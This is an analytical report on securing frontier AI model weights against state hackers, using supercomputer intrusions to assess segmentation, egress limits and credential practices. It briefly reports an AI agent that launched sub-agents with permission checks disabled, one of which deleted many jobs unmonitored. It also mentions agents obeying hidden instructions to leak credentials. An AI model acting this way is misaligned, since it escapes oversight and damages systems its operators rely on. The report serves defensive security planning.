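Only the intruder of 2003–2005 can be placed on the scale with much confidence. He was one person with little money, which fits OC2, although he kept going for 19 months rather than the few weeks OC2 describes. He got into military sites, so a low place on the scale doesn't mean an attacker will do little damage.

For the other intruders, the evidence shows only the minimum capability they needed, and a state agency could have carried out any of these intrusions. Kobalos took skill to write, and running it on several continents suggests OC3, though a gifted individual might have managed it. If Davenport is right that the most widespread campaign of 2020 used a zero-day, the intruders could find or buy an unknown flaw, which OC3 groups and some individuals can do. The Fugaku intruder needed no software flaw and was active for only four days, so OC2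 would have been enough.

Capable attackers often use simple methods because a zero-day is expensive and may stop working once a victim discovers it. A custom program can also help investigators link one operation to another, while a login with a stolen password looks normal. In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, told a security conference that persistence was usually enough to get into large networks, and that other routes were easier and less risky than zero-days.

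Some attackers exploit an unknown software flaw but still rely on someone opening an e-mail. In April 2011 somebody sent about 530 Oak Ridge employees an e-mail about staff benefits that seemed to come from the human resources department. It linked to a page that exploited an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer. Fifty-seven people clicked, and the attack infected two machines. The laboratory disconnected itself from the internet after finding that data was leaving.

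An AI company can therefore make a state's work harder by fixing the weaknesses that less capable intruders use. But a state that fails with a simple method can switch to one that takes more resources. The record of supercomputer intrusions includes many examples of the simple methods but almost none of the methods a state would turn to next.

AI is also making RAND's numbers harder to apply, because RAND rates an operation largely by how many people it needs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026. A team of three is closer in size to OC2 than to OC3, and a company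 at SL3 should be able to keep out a team of ten, although breaking into OpenAI isn't the same as reaching its weights.

### The December 2026 security reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

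Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, went slightly further, saying on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. A reviewer without that access can't test how well a company separates its networks or whether staff follow its rules, and the missing information could have changed the rating in either direction. Reuters couldn't verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions. The public evidence therefore can't distinguish a rating "at" SL3 from one "just below" it.

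The broader finding, that neither company could reliably stop a capable state, is better supported because Anthropic had already said so about itself. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states with "novel zero-day attack chains". ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3.

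The exclusion of those insiders helps explain Rosen's "not even fully". RAND puts insiders at OC3, together with crime syndicates, so a company ready for the syndicates but not for an employee with access to the weights meets only part of SL3. The reviewers may have reasoned differently, and there is less public information about OpenAI.

Anthropic kept the same exclusions in its next risk report, in August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Its claim about competitors is less reliable than its admission about itself, because it can't inspect their defences. Anthropic's report also lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six of them. The redactions may deny attackers useful information, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

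One incident in the report shows how a company can lose track of activity on its own machines. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. Security staff have other ways to detect intruders, but an intruder who took over that employee's account and deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed for longer.

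AI companies are recruiting people who know how states operate. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, told reporters that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the hiring suggests AI companies take the threat seriously.

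### What SL5 would have to withstand

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to turn the top level of RAND's scale into requirements that a company could follow. An SL5 system must by definition withstand OC5 attacks, so its designers have to plan for about 1,000 specialists attacking it over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is 100 times the limit for OC4 and about three times the cost of a $300 million training run, so a state would probably spend it only on a model that the developer had withheld from the public.

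An operation of this size can bypass the network. The standard cites US government specifications for rooms where staff handle secret material, for cables that are hard to tap, and for enclosures that block radio signals. The enclosures are needed because electronic equipment gives off faint signals, and someone nearby with the right receiver can sometimes recover data from them. Nobody has reported such an attack on a supercomputing centre.

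### Do companies need SL5 soon?

The case for moving quickly depends on how soon models will be valuable enough to justify an OC5 operation. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, its systems could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. But it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its planned major hardening of internal systems by 1 July 2027. If the forecast is right, Anthropic could have such models months before that hardening is in place.

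Recent discoveries about encryption give states more reason to target AI companies. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Spy agencies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so they have an obvious use for the findings or for a model that could reproduce them.

Anthropic also expects defence to become harder. According to the commentary, it gives three reasons in its August report: it is adding computing sites whose security varies, better models help attackers faster than defenders improve, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive each time it closes off another way of extracting a model's abilities. So defences against distillation, which are worth having for other reasons, may push a determined state towards a break-in.

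The main objection to SL5 is that no system in use can reliably keep out the most capable states. Intruders still get into the networks of intelligence agencies, which have far more experience of this threat than AI companies do. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Separating a network from the internet isn't a complete defense either. In 2008 malicious software from an infected memory stick spread into classified US military networks, and the Pentagon later blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

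These cases are good reasons not to promise that weights are safe, but SL5 is still a worthwhile target. Getting malicious software into an isolated network is easier than getting a file of several terabytes out. Stronger defences also reduce the number of attackers who can succeed. If only an OC5 operation can obtain the weights, most criminals and many states have no chance, and a state that is capable of such an operation has to give up other top-priority work to attempt it.

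Lost productivity is a stronger objection. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. In May 2026 Anthropic said that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though it had done little work on matching physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Running a finished model this way is easier than moving a whole research operation, as OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos suggests.

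Government help could reduce the cost. Rosen wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. New hardware might also help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes devices that would enforce the protection themselves. Such devices would take time to design, build and test, so a company that expects to need them in a few years can't wait for proof that a state is trying to steal its weights.

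SL4 is a more realistic target for the next year or two, and it would stop most state operations if RAND's scale is about right. It wouldn't stop a state that made stealing one model its top priority. Until companies can stop such a state, the only sure way to keep it from stealing a particularly dangerous model is not to train the model yet.

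## Which lessons about network segmentation transfer?

A public status page has to show figures from inside the machine, but its readers don't need to send anything back. At Fugaku, the connection between the page and the machine worked in both directions, and an intruder used it to reach the operations network. Before restarting the machine, RIKEN plans to separate public services from the management network and review the layout of the whole network.

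RIKEN could do this and still have a status page. A program inside the management network can write the figures to a file and send it to a web server outside, while a firewall blocks every connection that starts at the web server. An intruder who takes over the server then gets figures that were already public and has no route into the management network. An operator who doesn't trust a firewall can use a data diode, a device whose hardware carries data in only one direction.

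This is a small example of segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed traffic between them. AI companies need segmentation for the same reason. The victims of ShadowRay, a campaign against AI computing clusters, made much the same mistake by leaving a control interface open to the internet, which gave attackers a more direct route in.

### NIST's zones and the networks between them

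*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) recommends connecting the access, computing, storage and management zones with several physical networks. The management network reaches a small controller in each machine that can switch the machine on or off and install a new operating system, even if the existing one has crashed. A high-performance network links the compute nodes to one another and to storage. A user network may also connect the login nodes to the compute nodes. Each network has its own private addresses and kind of traffic, so unusual traffic is easier to notice.

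The boundaries between zones are weaker than they look on a diagram. On some systems, root access on one compute node amounts to root access on all of them, and whoever administers the compute nodes effectively controls the storage too. The scheduler also runs in the management zone with high privileges but takes requests from ordinary users, so a flaw in it could let a user perform administrative actions.

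Guo and colleagues describe their guide as conceptual, not a list of requirements. NIST's detailed controls are in a separate document, SP 800-234. *NIST draft recommends cybersecurity controls for 'high-performance computing systems'* (Livesay, 2025) reported on the draft. The final version, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), adapts 60 controls from NIST's general security catalogue and names AI models among the things to protect.

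The overlay starts from NIST's "moderate" baseline, which is for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That suits most academic centres. It is probably too low for frontier model weights but would still be a useful minimum. The draft SL5 standard uses the same catalogue of controls and is meant to build on a US Defense Department baseline for classified systems. A company could therefore start with NIST's overlay and add the stricter controls later.

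### The same zones on an AI cluster

The table applies NIST's zones to a frontier AI cluster. The last row has no counterpart in NIST's four zones.

| Zone | On a frontier AI cluster | Traffic that must cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Access | VPN gateways, login nodes and internal web tools | Staff logins and code come in; results go out |
| Computing | GPU machines and their interconnect | Jobs and training data come in; checkpoints and logs go out |
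| Storage | Training data, checkpoints and finished weights | Data and checkpoints come in; weights go to the machines that run them |
| Management | Scheduler, account directory, stored secrets and hardware controllers | Job requests, status reports and logs come in; commands go out to the machines |
| Serving | Machines that run the finished model for customers | Weights and customers' requests come in; answers go out |

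The heaviest traffic on this list is between computing and storage. Limiting bandwidth there would leave expensive processors idle, so an operator can't do much to slow down a thief at that point. Much less data has to cross the boundary between the cluster and the outside world, and most of those transfers are small.

### Isolating the management network

Isolation puts the administrators' controls on a separate network, so an attacker who steals a user's password or hijacks a web server reaches a part of the system with no path to those controls.

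Separating the management network barely slows the cluster, because management traffic is light and usually runs over ordinary Ethernet instead of the fast interconnect. The operator has to buy extra cables and switches, and administrators have to log in twice.

Of the four lessons, this one transfers best. A path like the one at Fugaku can exist on any cluster, whatever its processors or users. But isolation works only under certain conditions:

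- Everything that can give administrative commands has to be inside the boundary, including the account directory. Fugaku and RIKYU shared a directory, so separating the two machines' other networks would not have protected RIKYU's user details.
- Automated pipelines and AI agents that can change the infrastructure count as administrators. If an agent on an ordinary compute node holds such a credential, and the node can reach the controls, the agent connects the two zones.
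- The company has to control the management network or trust whoever does. One that rents processors also depends on its provider's management network, and the intrusion at Sakura Internet showed that customers can't close that route themselves.

### Filtering traffic between zones

Once management is separate, the operator still has to decide what traffic to allow between the other zones. The usual method is to block everything and write a rule for each exception that specifies the source, destination and service.

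Checking these rules one at a time would probably not have protected Fugaku, since RIKEN blames a combination of individual settings. A better check is to start from each public machine and work out what an intruder could reach in one step, then two, and so on, including any accounts each machine can use. Software can do much of this from configuration files and repeat it after every change. The software will miss connections nobody recorded, so the operator also needs people to try to break in.

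Filtering traffic is easy at the edge of a cluster but impractical inside the interconnect. If 8,000 GPUs each have a link of 400 gigabits per second, together they can send 3.2 million gigabits per second, and inspecting it all would take 32,000 firewalls that each handle 100 gigabits per second. The added delay would also slow training, because the processors constantly wait for one another's results.

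Software on each machine can't easily enforce network segmentation instead. As Guo and colleagues explain, machines on a fast interconnect often read and write one another's memory directly. This may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the protections it provides.

Operators can still divide a fast interconnect into groups. InfiniBand switches, for example, can stop machines in one group from exchanging data with another with little loss of speed, because they don't inspect the data. This would help on a research cluster with many small jobs, but not within a large training job, whose processors all have to be in the same group.

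The lesson therefore transfers to the boundaries around the interconnect, but only partly to the interconnect itself. Guo and colleagues suggest sorting machines into external, internal and backend nodes, setting different rules for each, and measuring how much each security tool slows the system. An AI company could put its strictest filters on login nodes and web tools, where a few milliseconds of delay hardly matter.

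### Patching without stopping the whole machine

At Bath, emptying the supercomputer of jobs for an update could take a week or more. An operator can avoid this by updating a few nodes at a time. The scheduler stops assigning new jobs to a node, waits for its current job to finish, restarts it with an updated operating system and then starts assigning it jobs again. If jobs last up to seven days, as they did at Meta, every compute node gets the update in about a week, and each is idle for only a few minutes.

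Restarting also helps keep one user's data from reaching the next. Guo and colleagues recommend cleaning compute nodes between jobs because data can remain in a processor's memory. Their suggested methods include rebooting the node and resetting its GPUs.

Even restarting a machine after every job would probably take up little of a cluster's time. Meta's two research clusters had about 24,000 GPUs and took in about 11,000 jobs a day. If each job used one machine with eight GPUs and each restart took five minutes, the restarts would use about 1.3 per cent of the clusters' time. Jobs that use many machines would raise the figure, while restarting only when there is a patch would reduce it.

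A training run that occupies every processor for weeks has no gaps between jobs, so the company has to interrupt it. But the run already saves checkpoints, so it can resume from the latest one. At $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 16,000 GPUs for an hour costs $32,000, or about a ten-thousandth of the cost of a $300 million run. AI companies can therefore interrupt their largest jobs more cheaply than an HPC centre whose users haven't saved their work.

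Shared components are harder to update. Restarting the only storage server stops everyone's work, so the operator needs a second server that can take over. File systems also depend on software in each node's kernel, which may not work with a new operating system, as Bath found. A small test cluster with the same storage software would reveal such problems earlier.

AI companies should adopt rolling updates, but only one of the three supercomputer cases, the one from 2003–2005, clearly involved flaws that faster patching might have fixed in time.

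### Restricting outgoing connections

An intruder needs outgoing connections to receive instructions, attack the next site and send out stolen files. In 2020, Bath's system administrator recommended blocking these connections to prevent attacks on other sites. As with internal traffic, the safest rule is to block all connections except those to listed destinations.

This doesn't slow the interconnect, because traffic to the internet uses other links. It inconveniences researchers, who download software and data from many places. A proxy, a machine that fetches these downloads for them, can help, but Guo and colleagues warn that proxies introduce their own security risks.

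HPC centres can't restrict outgoing traffic very tightly, because they have to send large data sets to other institutions. Many do this through a Science DMZ, a section of the network with dedicated transfer machines and simpler filtering than an ordinary firewall provides. 凤凰网 noted that opening Fugaku to outside researchers had increased the risk of attack, but that too many restrictions would defeat the purpose of opening it.

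A frontier AI cluster takes in huge amounts of training data but seldom has to send a comparable amount outside the company. Companies do move weights between their own sites, but they can use a separate, closely guarded route for this. So the lesson applies to AI companies, which can follow it more strictly than the HPC centres it comes from.

If the list of permitted destinations includes a public code-hosting or file-storage service, an intruder can open an account there and upload stolen files. The list also doesn't control how much data leaves.

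### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected zone in a given time. It takes advantage of the size of the weights, which is otherwise mostly a nuisance to their owner. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate:

*t* = *S* / *r*

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1,250 megabytes per second, so copying the weights takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The table shows how the result changes if the thief adapts.

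| Situation | Data to send | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 TB | 1,250 MB/s | 27 minutes |
| One exit with a limit | 2 TB | 1 MB/s | 23 days |
| The thief first shrinks the file to a quarter | 0.5 TB | 1 MB/s | 6 days |
| Ten exits, each with its own limit | 2 TB | 10 MB/s | 2.3 days |
| Ten exits and the smaller file | 0.5 TB | 10 MB/s | 14 hours |
| The thief uses only a tenth of one exit's limit | 2 TB | 0.1 MB/s | 231 days |

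A thief could realistically shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. The smaller copy would be somewhat worse than the original but could still be very useful. Ordinary compression may not save much space.

The easiest mistake may be to miss an exit. A company might limit a cluster's main internet connection but forget a backup link, a cloud provider's storage network, or a connection to another site with weaker controls. The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the zone across all exits.

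The limit mainly gives the company time to detect a theft before it is complete. The Fugaku intruder was active for four days, long enough to send about 346 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second. That is 17 per cent of the imaginary model, and probably not enough to run it. But somebody had access to Sakura's sales system for almost three years, which is enough for even the slowest theft in the table. The company therefore has to look for small, steady flows as well as sudden large ones.

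The calculation does not apply to a thief who walks out with a disk. Someone who can plug in a drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second can copy the 2-terabyte file in about 33 minutes.

An egress limit also does little to protect small amounts of data. All 430 private keys from Fugaku would pass through the 1-megabyte limit in about two seconds. RAND points out that the techniques behind a model can also leak through low-bandwidth channels.

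The lowest limit a company can set depends on how much the model has to send out. At about 4.5 bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second carries roughly 220,000 tokens per second, enough for about 4,400 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. That would suit many internal research projects, but a popular chatbot would need much more, so its provider couldn't keep the weights behind a single exit that slow.

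### What Anthropic has put in place

Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The reasoning was the same as in the calculation. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes, the company said it expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

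That was a goal for the future. At the time, Anthropic described its egress bandwidth controls as a "preliminary implementation" and said they made it easier to monitor access to the weights. It also planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, which matters for an egress limit because a single forgotten exception can let data out without any limit.

Some of Anthropic's models run on other companies' machines. Anthropic says these partners must have equivalent controls, including separation between systems and audit logs. Its list of controls doesn't mention egress limits, though it may be incomplete. An egress limit at Anthropic's own sites wouldn't slow a thief who copied the weights from a partner's site.

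Anthropic has since revised the weight security appendix of its risk report because AI is becoming more capable of carrying out cyberattacks, according to a commentary on the August 2026 report (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the actual rate, the number of exits or any test results. A company has good reasons to withhold some of this, but without it outsiders can't tell whether copying a model would take hours or months.

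### The network requirements of the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (SL5 Task Force, 2026), written with the most capable state attackers in mind, goes much further. It is still a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026), and the non-profit group that wrote it lists an update on 4 June.

The draft allows no connection between the protected network and any outside network, and no publicly accessible components. A status page attached to the operations network, as at Fugaku, would break both rules. A public chatbot would also break them, so the design is for developing a model and using it inside the company.

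Within this network, the weights are kept in smaller zones called weight enclaves. The main rules for an enclave concern its boundary:

- Each enclave is in a single building or site, and no network connects one enclave directly to another.
- Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise the limit.
- Only approved and digitally signed code may run inside. Researchers can't try out code there interactively, so they do most experiments in the wider protected network.
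- Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft also suggests ways to send less data out. A company could summarise results inside the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. This would allow more useful work under a low limit on outbound data.

Sites within the protected network may connect to one another, but their traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Inside an enclave, the AI processors must encrypt what they send one another. This encryption covers the part of the cluster where firewalls are impractical. It protects against someone tapping the cables, but not against an intruder whose code is already running on a processor. The draft relies on signed code, and on processors whose memory the host machine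 can't access, to guard against such an intruder. Current processors don't fully meet these requirements.

The rules would be hardest on a company that trains one model at several sites. Those sites have to exchange updates that can be about as large as the weights, and an egress limit would slow an update as much as a theft. A 2-terabyte update sent at 1 megabyte per second would take the same 23 days. The drafters speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day on physical media, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule. They have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough instead.

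They also leave the limit open, since it depends on the size of the model and how long the company expects to need to catch a thief. If the company needed 30 days to detect and stop the theft of a 2-terabyte model, the limit for all exits combined would have to be below about 0.8 megabytes per second. If the thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, the limit would have to be below about 0.2 megabytes per second.

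## Which lessons about credentials transfer?

An egress limit won't stop anything as small as a private key, so the defender has to make a stolen credential useless, or nearly so, by the time someone tries it. HPC centres have found several ways to do this, and most are easier for an AI company.

### How stored keys spread an intrusion

An intruder who steals a private key can look for machines that accept it in known_hosts, a file stored beside the key that lists the user's past connections. The key itself doesn't show where it works, but the intruder can try it on each machine in the list. SSH keeps the list to protect the user. It stores each machine's public key on the first connection and warns the user if a different key appears later, which could mean that an impostor has answered.

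*Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (Schechter, Jung and colleagues, 2006) describes logs from a site attacked in 2004, which showed the intruder reading known_hosts and then immediately connecting to the machines listed in it. The researchers, from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, asked users and administrators to run a script that collected these lists with the addresses disguised. eWeek's *Researchers Reveal Holes in Grid* (2005) reported an early count of more than 8,000 addresses from 92 systems, and the final paper reported 12,035 from 173 machines.

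An intruder who started from a typical machine in the study could reach more than a hundred others in two steps and about 2,000 in three, assuming they could break into every machine on every list. A stolen key opens only some of those machines. Still, Schechter and colleagues estimated that one list entry replaces between 10 and 2,000 blind attempts to find a machine running SSH, and blind attempts are more likely to set off an alarm.

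Most of the danger came from a few users. The lists of the best-connected 5 per cent, about 124 accounts, together covered more than three quarters of the addresses. A centre that can't change everyone's habits could start with these users.

The researchers also proposed a way to hide the lists, and the developers of OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, adopted it. SSH can store a scrambled form of each address, called a hash, that lets it recognise a machine without being able to read the name back. A determined thief can still hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses of the older internet type and look for a match. The user's settings file and command history may also name the machines in plain text, so protecting the keys matters more than hiding the lists.

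### A rule that the receiving machine can't check

Of the 447 private keys in the MIT study, 276 (62 per cent) had no passphrase. Twenty years later, 54 per cent of the keys an intruder took from Fugaku had none. The MIT keys came from volunteers, so the difference between the two shares may mean nothing. In both samples, most keys lacked a passphrase, which is the only thing that protects a key once it has been copied.

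Users had little reason to set a passphrase. They would have to type it regularly every day, while the main benefit would go to the site they connect to, which can't tell whether a key has one. If 54 per cent of keys typically lack a passphrase, five keys chosen at random will include at least one unprotected key 98 per cent of the time. A site that accepts keys from outside should therefore assume that some of them are unprotected, whatever its rules require.

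Fugaku's login controls followed the usual advice. According to RIKEN (2021), users logged in with key pairs and the centre suspended expired accounts. These controls protected access to Fugaku, but the 430 stolen keys were for machines elsewhere.

However, the site that stores a private key can check whether it is encrypted. The MIT script recorded this for each key it found, and an HPC centre could run a similar scan of its home directories every night and write to the owners of unencrypted keys. Staff time for this may be hard to find, because the scan would mostly protect other institutions.

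A passphrase also protects a stolen key less than it seems to. A thief who has the key file can guess as often as he likes without anyone noticing, and an altered SSH program like the one from 2003–2005 would record the passphrase as the user typed it. 日本時事新聞 reported that RIKEN asked the owners of all the stolen keys, including the 197 with passphrases, to cancel them.

### Multifactor login

Multifactor login requires a second proof of identity as well as the password or key, so someone who has only the stolen file can't log in. The receiving site can enforce it without knowing how users store their passwords or keys. That is why Kyoto University turned to it on the day RIKEN announced the Fugaku intrusion.

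American centres adopted multi-factor authentication earlier, but unevenly. NERSC (2018), an Energy Department computing centre in Berkeley, told users in September 2018 that it was the only major facility in its programme that did not require it. According to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, users now need their password and a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds and works only once. By contrast, the *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* page from ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on many academic machines, mentions providers that "have already or plan to" introduce it.

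Multi-factor authentication needn't be expensive. *Securing HPC*, presented at a supercomputing conference in 2017, describes a low-cost, open-source system that covered more than 10,000 accounts. In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, NERSC's staff consider their project a success but say the more difficult challenges were "largely social rather than technical".

There is less evidence on how well multifactor login works at HPC centres. The University of Florida reports 99.7 per cent fewer compromised accounts since adopting it, but published that figure when announcing that it would extend the requirement to SSH logins on its supercomputer. The figure therefore predates that change, and is good evidence about stolen university passwords but almost none about stolen SSH keys. It also leaves out any compromise that the university didn't notice.

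Programs can't answer a multifactor prompt on a phone. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a plan for the American side of two particle physics experiments, explains that strict multifactor rules prevent the experiments from submitting jobs automatically. As a compromise, some centres accepted a key if the connection came from one of a few listed internet addresses. This stops a thief who copies the key to another machine, but not an intruder on the listed machine, who has both the key and the right address.

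Other centres make exceptions. UT Austin's *About TACC Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* lists two services for moving and managing data, Globus and iRODS, that don't require a second factor at the university's supercomputing centre. It also suggests "reversing your work flow", which presumably means having the supercomputer fetch its work from outside so that no outside program has to log in. That removes the need for an exception, and an AI company could do the same.

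Attackers can also steal one-time codes, using a fake login page that asks for the code and passes it to them within seconds. In 2022 attackers sent employees of Cloudflare, a network company, text messages that led to such a page, and three employees entered their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required hardware keys, small devices that work only at the genuine site's address. A similar attack succeeded at Twilio, a messaging company.

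### Certificates that expire

An SSH certificate expires at a set time, while an ordinary SSH key works until somebody removes it from the machine that accepts it. NERSC built a service called sshproxy that issues certificates after a multifactor login. They last 24 hours by default, and users can get longer ones with permission (NERSC, 2019). This also solves part of the automation problem, because a researcher can log in once and let her scripts run for the rest of the day.

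*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller version at Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol designed for 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs. On her laptop, a researcher runs a small program that sends her public key to an identity service and opens a web page, where she logs in with her university account. The service checks that she belongs to an active project and signs her public key, together with a list of her accounts and an expiry time. The login node trusts that signature, so it doesn't need to keep a permanent copy of her key.

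A student's login stops working when her project ends or her university closes her account, so nobody in Bristol has to keep track of who has left. She also gets a separate Linux account for each project, which limits what someone who steals one account can read.

If all the stolen Fugaku keys had depended on 24-hour certificates, every certificate would have expired by the end of 14 November, the day after the intruder was last active. RIKEN e-mailed its users on the 15th, so the keys would have been useless before most of their owners knew about the theft. The intruder could still have tried each key on the day he took it.

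Expiry protects much less against someone who is already close to the weights. Without an egress limit, copying the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example takes 27 minutes, so an attacker could copy it twice before a one-hour credential expires.

The Bristol team finished the work in less than six months. The team was small and had few users to move from an older system, which Alam and colleagues call "highly advantageous". The team tested part of the system with 45 trainees who logged in at the same time. Most liked it, though some who knew only traditional clusters did not. The test shows that the system is usable, but how it would hold up against intruders is still unknown.

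### Keys that nobody can copy, and keys that somebody has to cancel

A hardware key generates a private key internally and never releases it. When the user logs in, the device produces the signature itself, usually after the user touches it. An intruder who searches every directory on the cluster therefore won't find the private key. Isambard-AI requires hardware keys for its roughly 20 administrators.

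If each person needs two $50 devices, one of them a spare, equipping all 4,222 Fugaku users would cost about $420,000, or half a per cent of the machine's annual budget. A company with 300 people on its cluster would pay $30,000. Posting devices to researchers around the world and replacing lost ones would probably be harder than paying for them.

A centre can also keep private keys off shared storage. SSH lets users connect from one supercomputer to another while the key stays on their laptop, where a program called an agent answers requests for signatures. But Schechter and colleagues warned that whoever controls the intermediate machine can ask the agent to sign for other connections too. Isambard-AI's gateway machine avoids this by passing the encrypted connection through to the login node, so it doesn't need the user's key or agent.

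If a key leaks, it has to be removed from every machine that accepts it. RIKEN had to leave this to the keys' owners, who may not remember every machine, and there is no central list. An intruder who has already used a stolen key may also have added their own key to the account, so removing the stolen one isn't always enough.

In 2020, Davenport worried that disabling every SSH key would inconvenience users. He has since concluded that the SSH ecosystem "isn't fit for this hostile environment". He argues that it suited a time when attackers were outside, listening to the network.

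With certificates, an operator can end access by issuing no new ones and waiting a day for the existing ones to expire. Isambard-AI also has a "kill switch" that cuts off one user or closes the whole gateway, and people outside its own team can operate it. A similar switch could have saved hours at Bath in 2020, when the machine's manager was on leave.

### The stray keys of an AI company

An AI company may have few SSH keys in home directories, but its other credentials can also end up in the wrong place. The table shows how the remedies apply to them.

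| Credential | How it strays | Remedy | What makes the remedy harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud token, which opens storage or rented machines | A researcher saves it in a file on shared storage | A token that expires within hours | A training run that lasts weeks has to keep renewing it |
| Build-system secret, which lets an automated pipeline fetch or publish software | Malicious code in a library reads it during a build | A new token for each build, with permission for that build only | The malicious code can use the token until the build ends |
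| Service account, under which a program runs unattended | Several programs share it and nobody knows which | A key inside the machine's security chip, so that it works only from there | Nobody is present to answer a login prompt |
| AI agent's credential | The agent writes it to a file, or obeys hidden instructions to send it out | A separate identity for each agent, with few permissions, that ends with the task | An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour |

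Expiry times carry over well to all four kinds of credential. Multifactor login doesn't, because three of the four are used by software, with no person present to supply a second factor. For those three, the physicists' compromise of tying a key to a known machine is a better model, and a security chip identifies the machine more reliably than an internet address does.

AI agents need the most care. Hardware keys and one-time codes offer no protection when an agent uses a researcher's credentials, because she has already passed those checks for it. If the agent has its own identity, the company can cancel its access without locking her out.

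Companies can lose track of credentials too. In October 2023 an intruder stole files from Okta, which runs login services for other companies, and got some of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one token and three service accounts, which it wrongly thought were unused. The next month an attacker used them to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki and some of its source code. Hardware keys had stopped the attackers who tried to get in through employees in 2022, but they didn't protect these credentials, which weren't tied to any employee.

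### One login for everything

A company has an advantage here over an HPC centre because its employees log in through one directory that it controls. Isambard-AI relies on its users' home universities to confirm who they are, through eduGAIN, an international network of more than 8,000 identity providers and services. Alam and colleagues say that one of eduGAIN's main challenges is its lack of control over how well each member checks identities. They also had to set up a separate login for people outside the network, including staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

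An AI company can make hardware keys a condition of employment and configure its servers to refuse ordinary SSH keys. An HPC centre that imposed the same requirements would lock out some researchers it exists to support. An AI company can also end all of a person's access with one change.

The same single login lets a thief reach many systems with one stolen credential, which is why Bath had to reset users' main university accounts after the break-in on its supercomputer. Staff also wrote to users' personal addresses and kept the service desk open out of hours so that people could get back in.

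An attacker who takes over the login system itself can do much more damage than one who steals a few passwords. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read e-mail at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. The group didn't need anybody's password or second factor. The key dated from 2016, so the case is also a warning about certificates that last only a day, which are of little help if a thief has the key that signs them.

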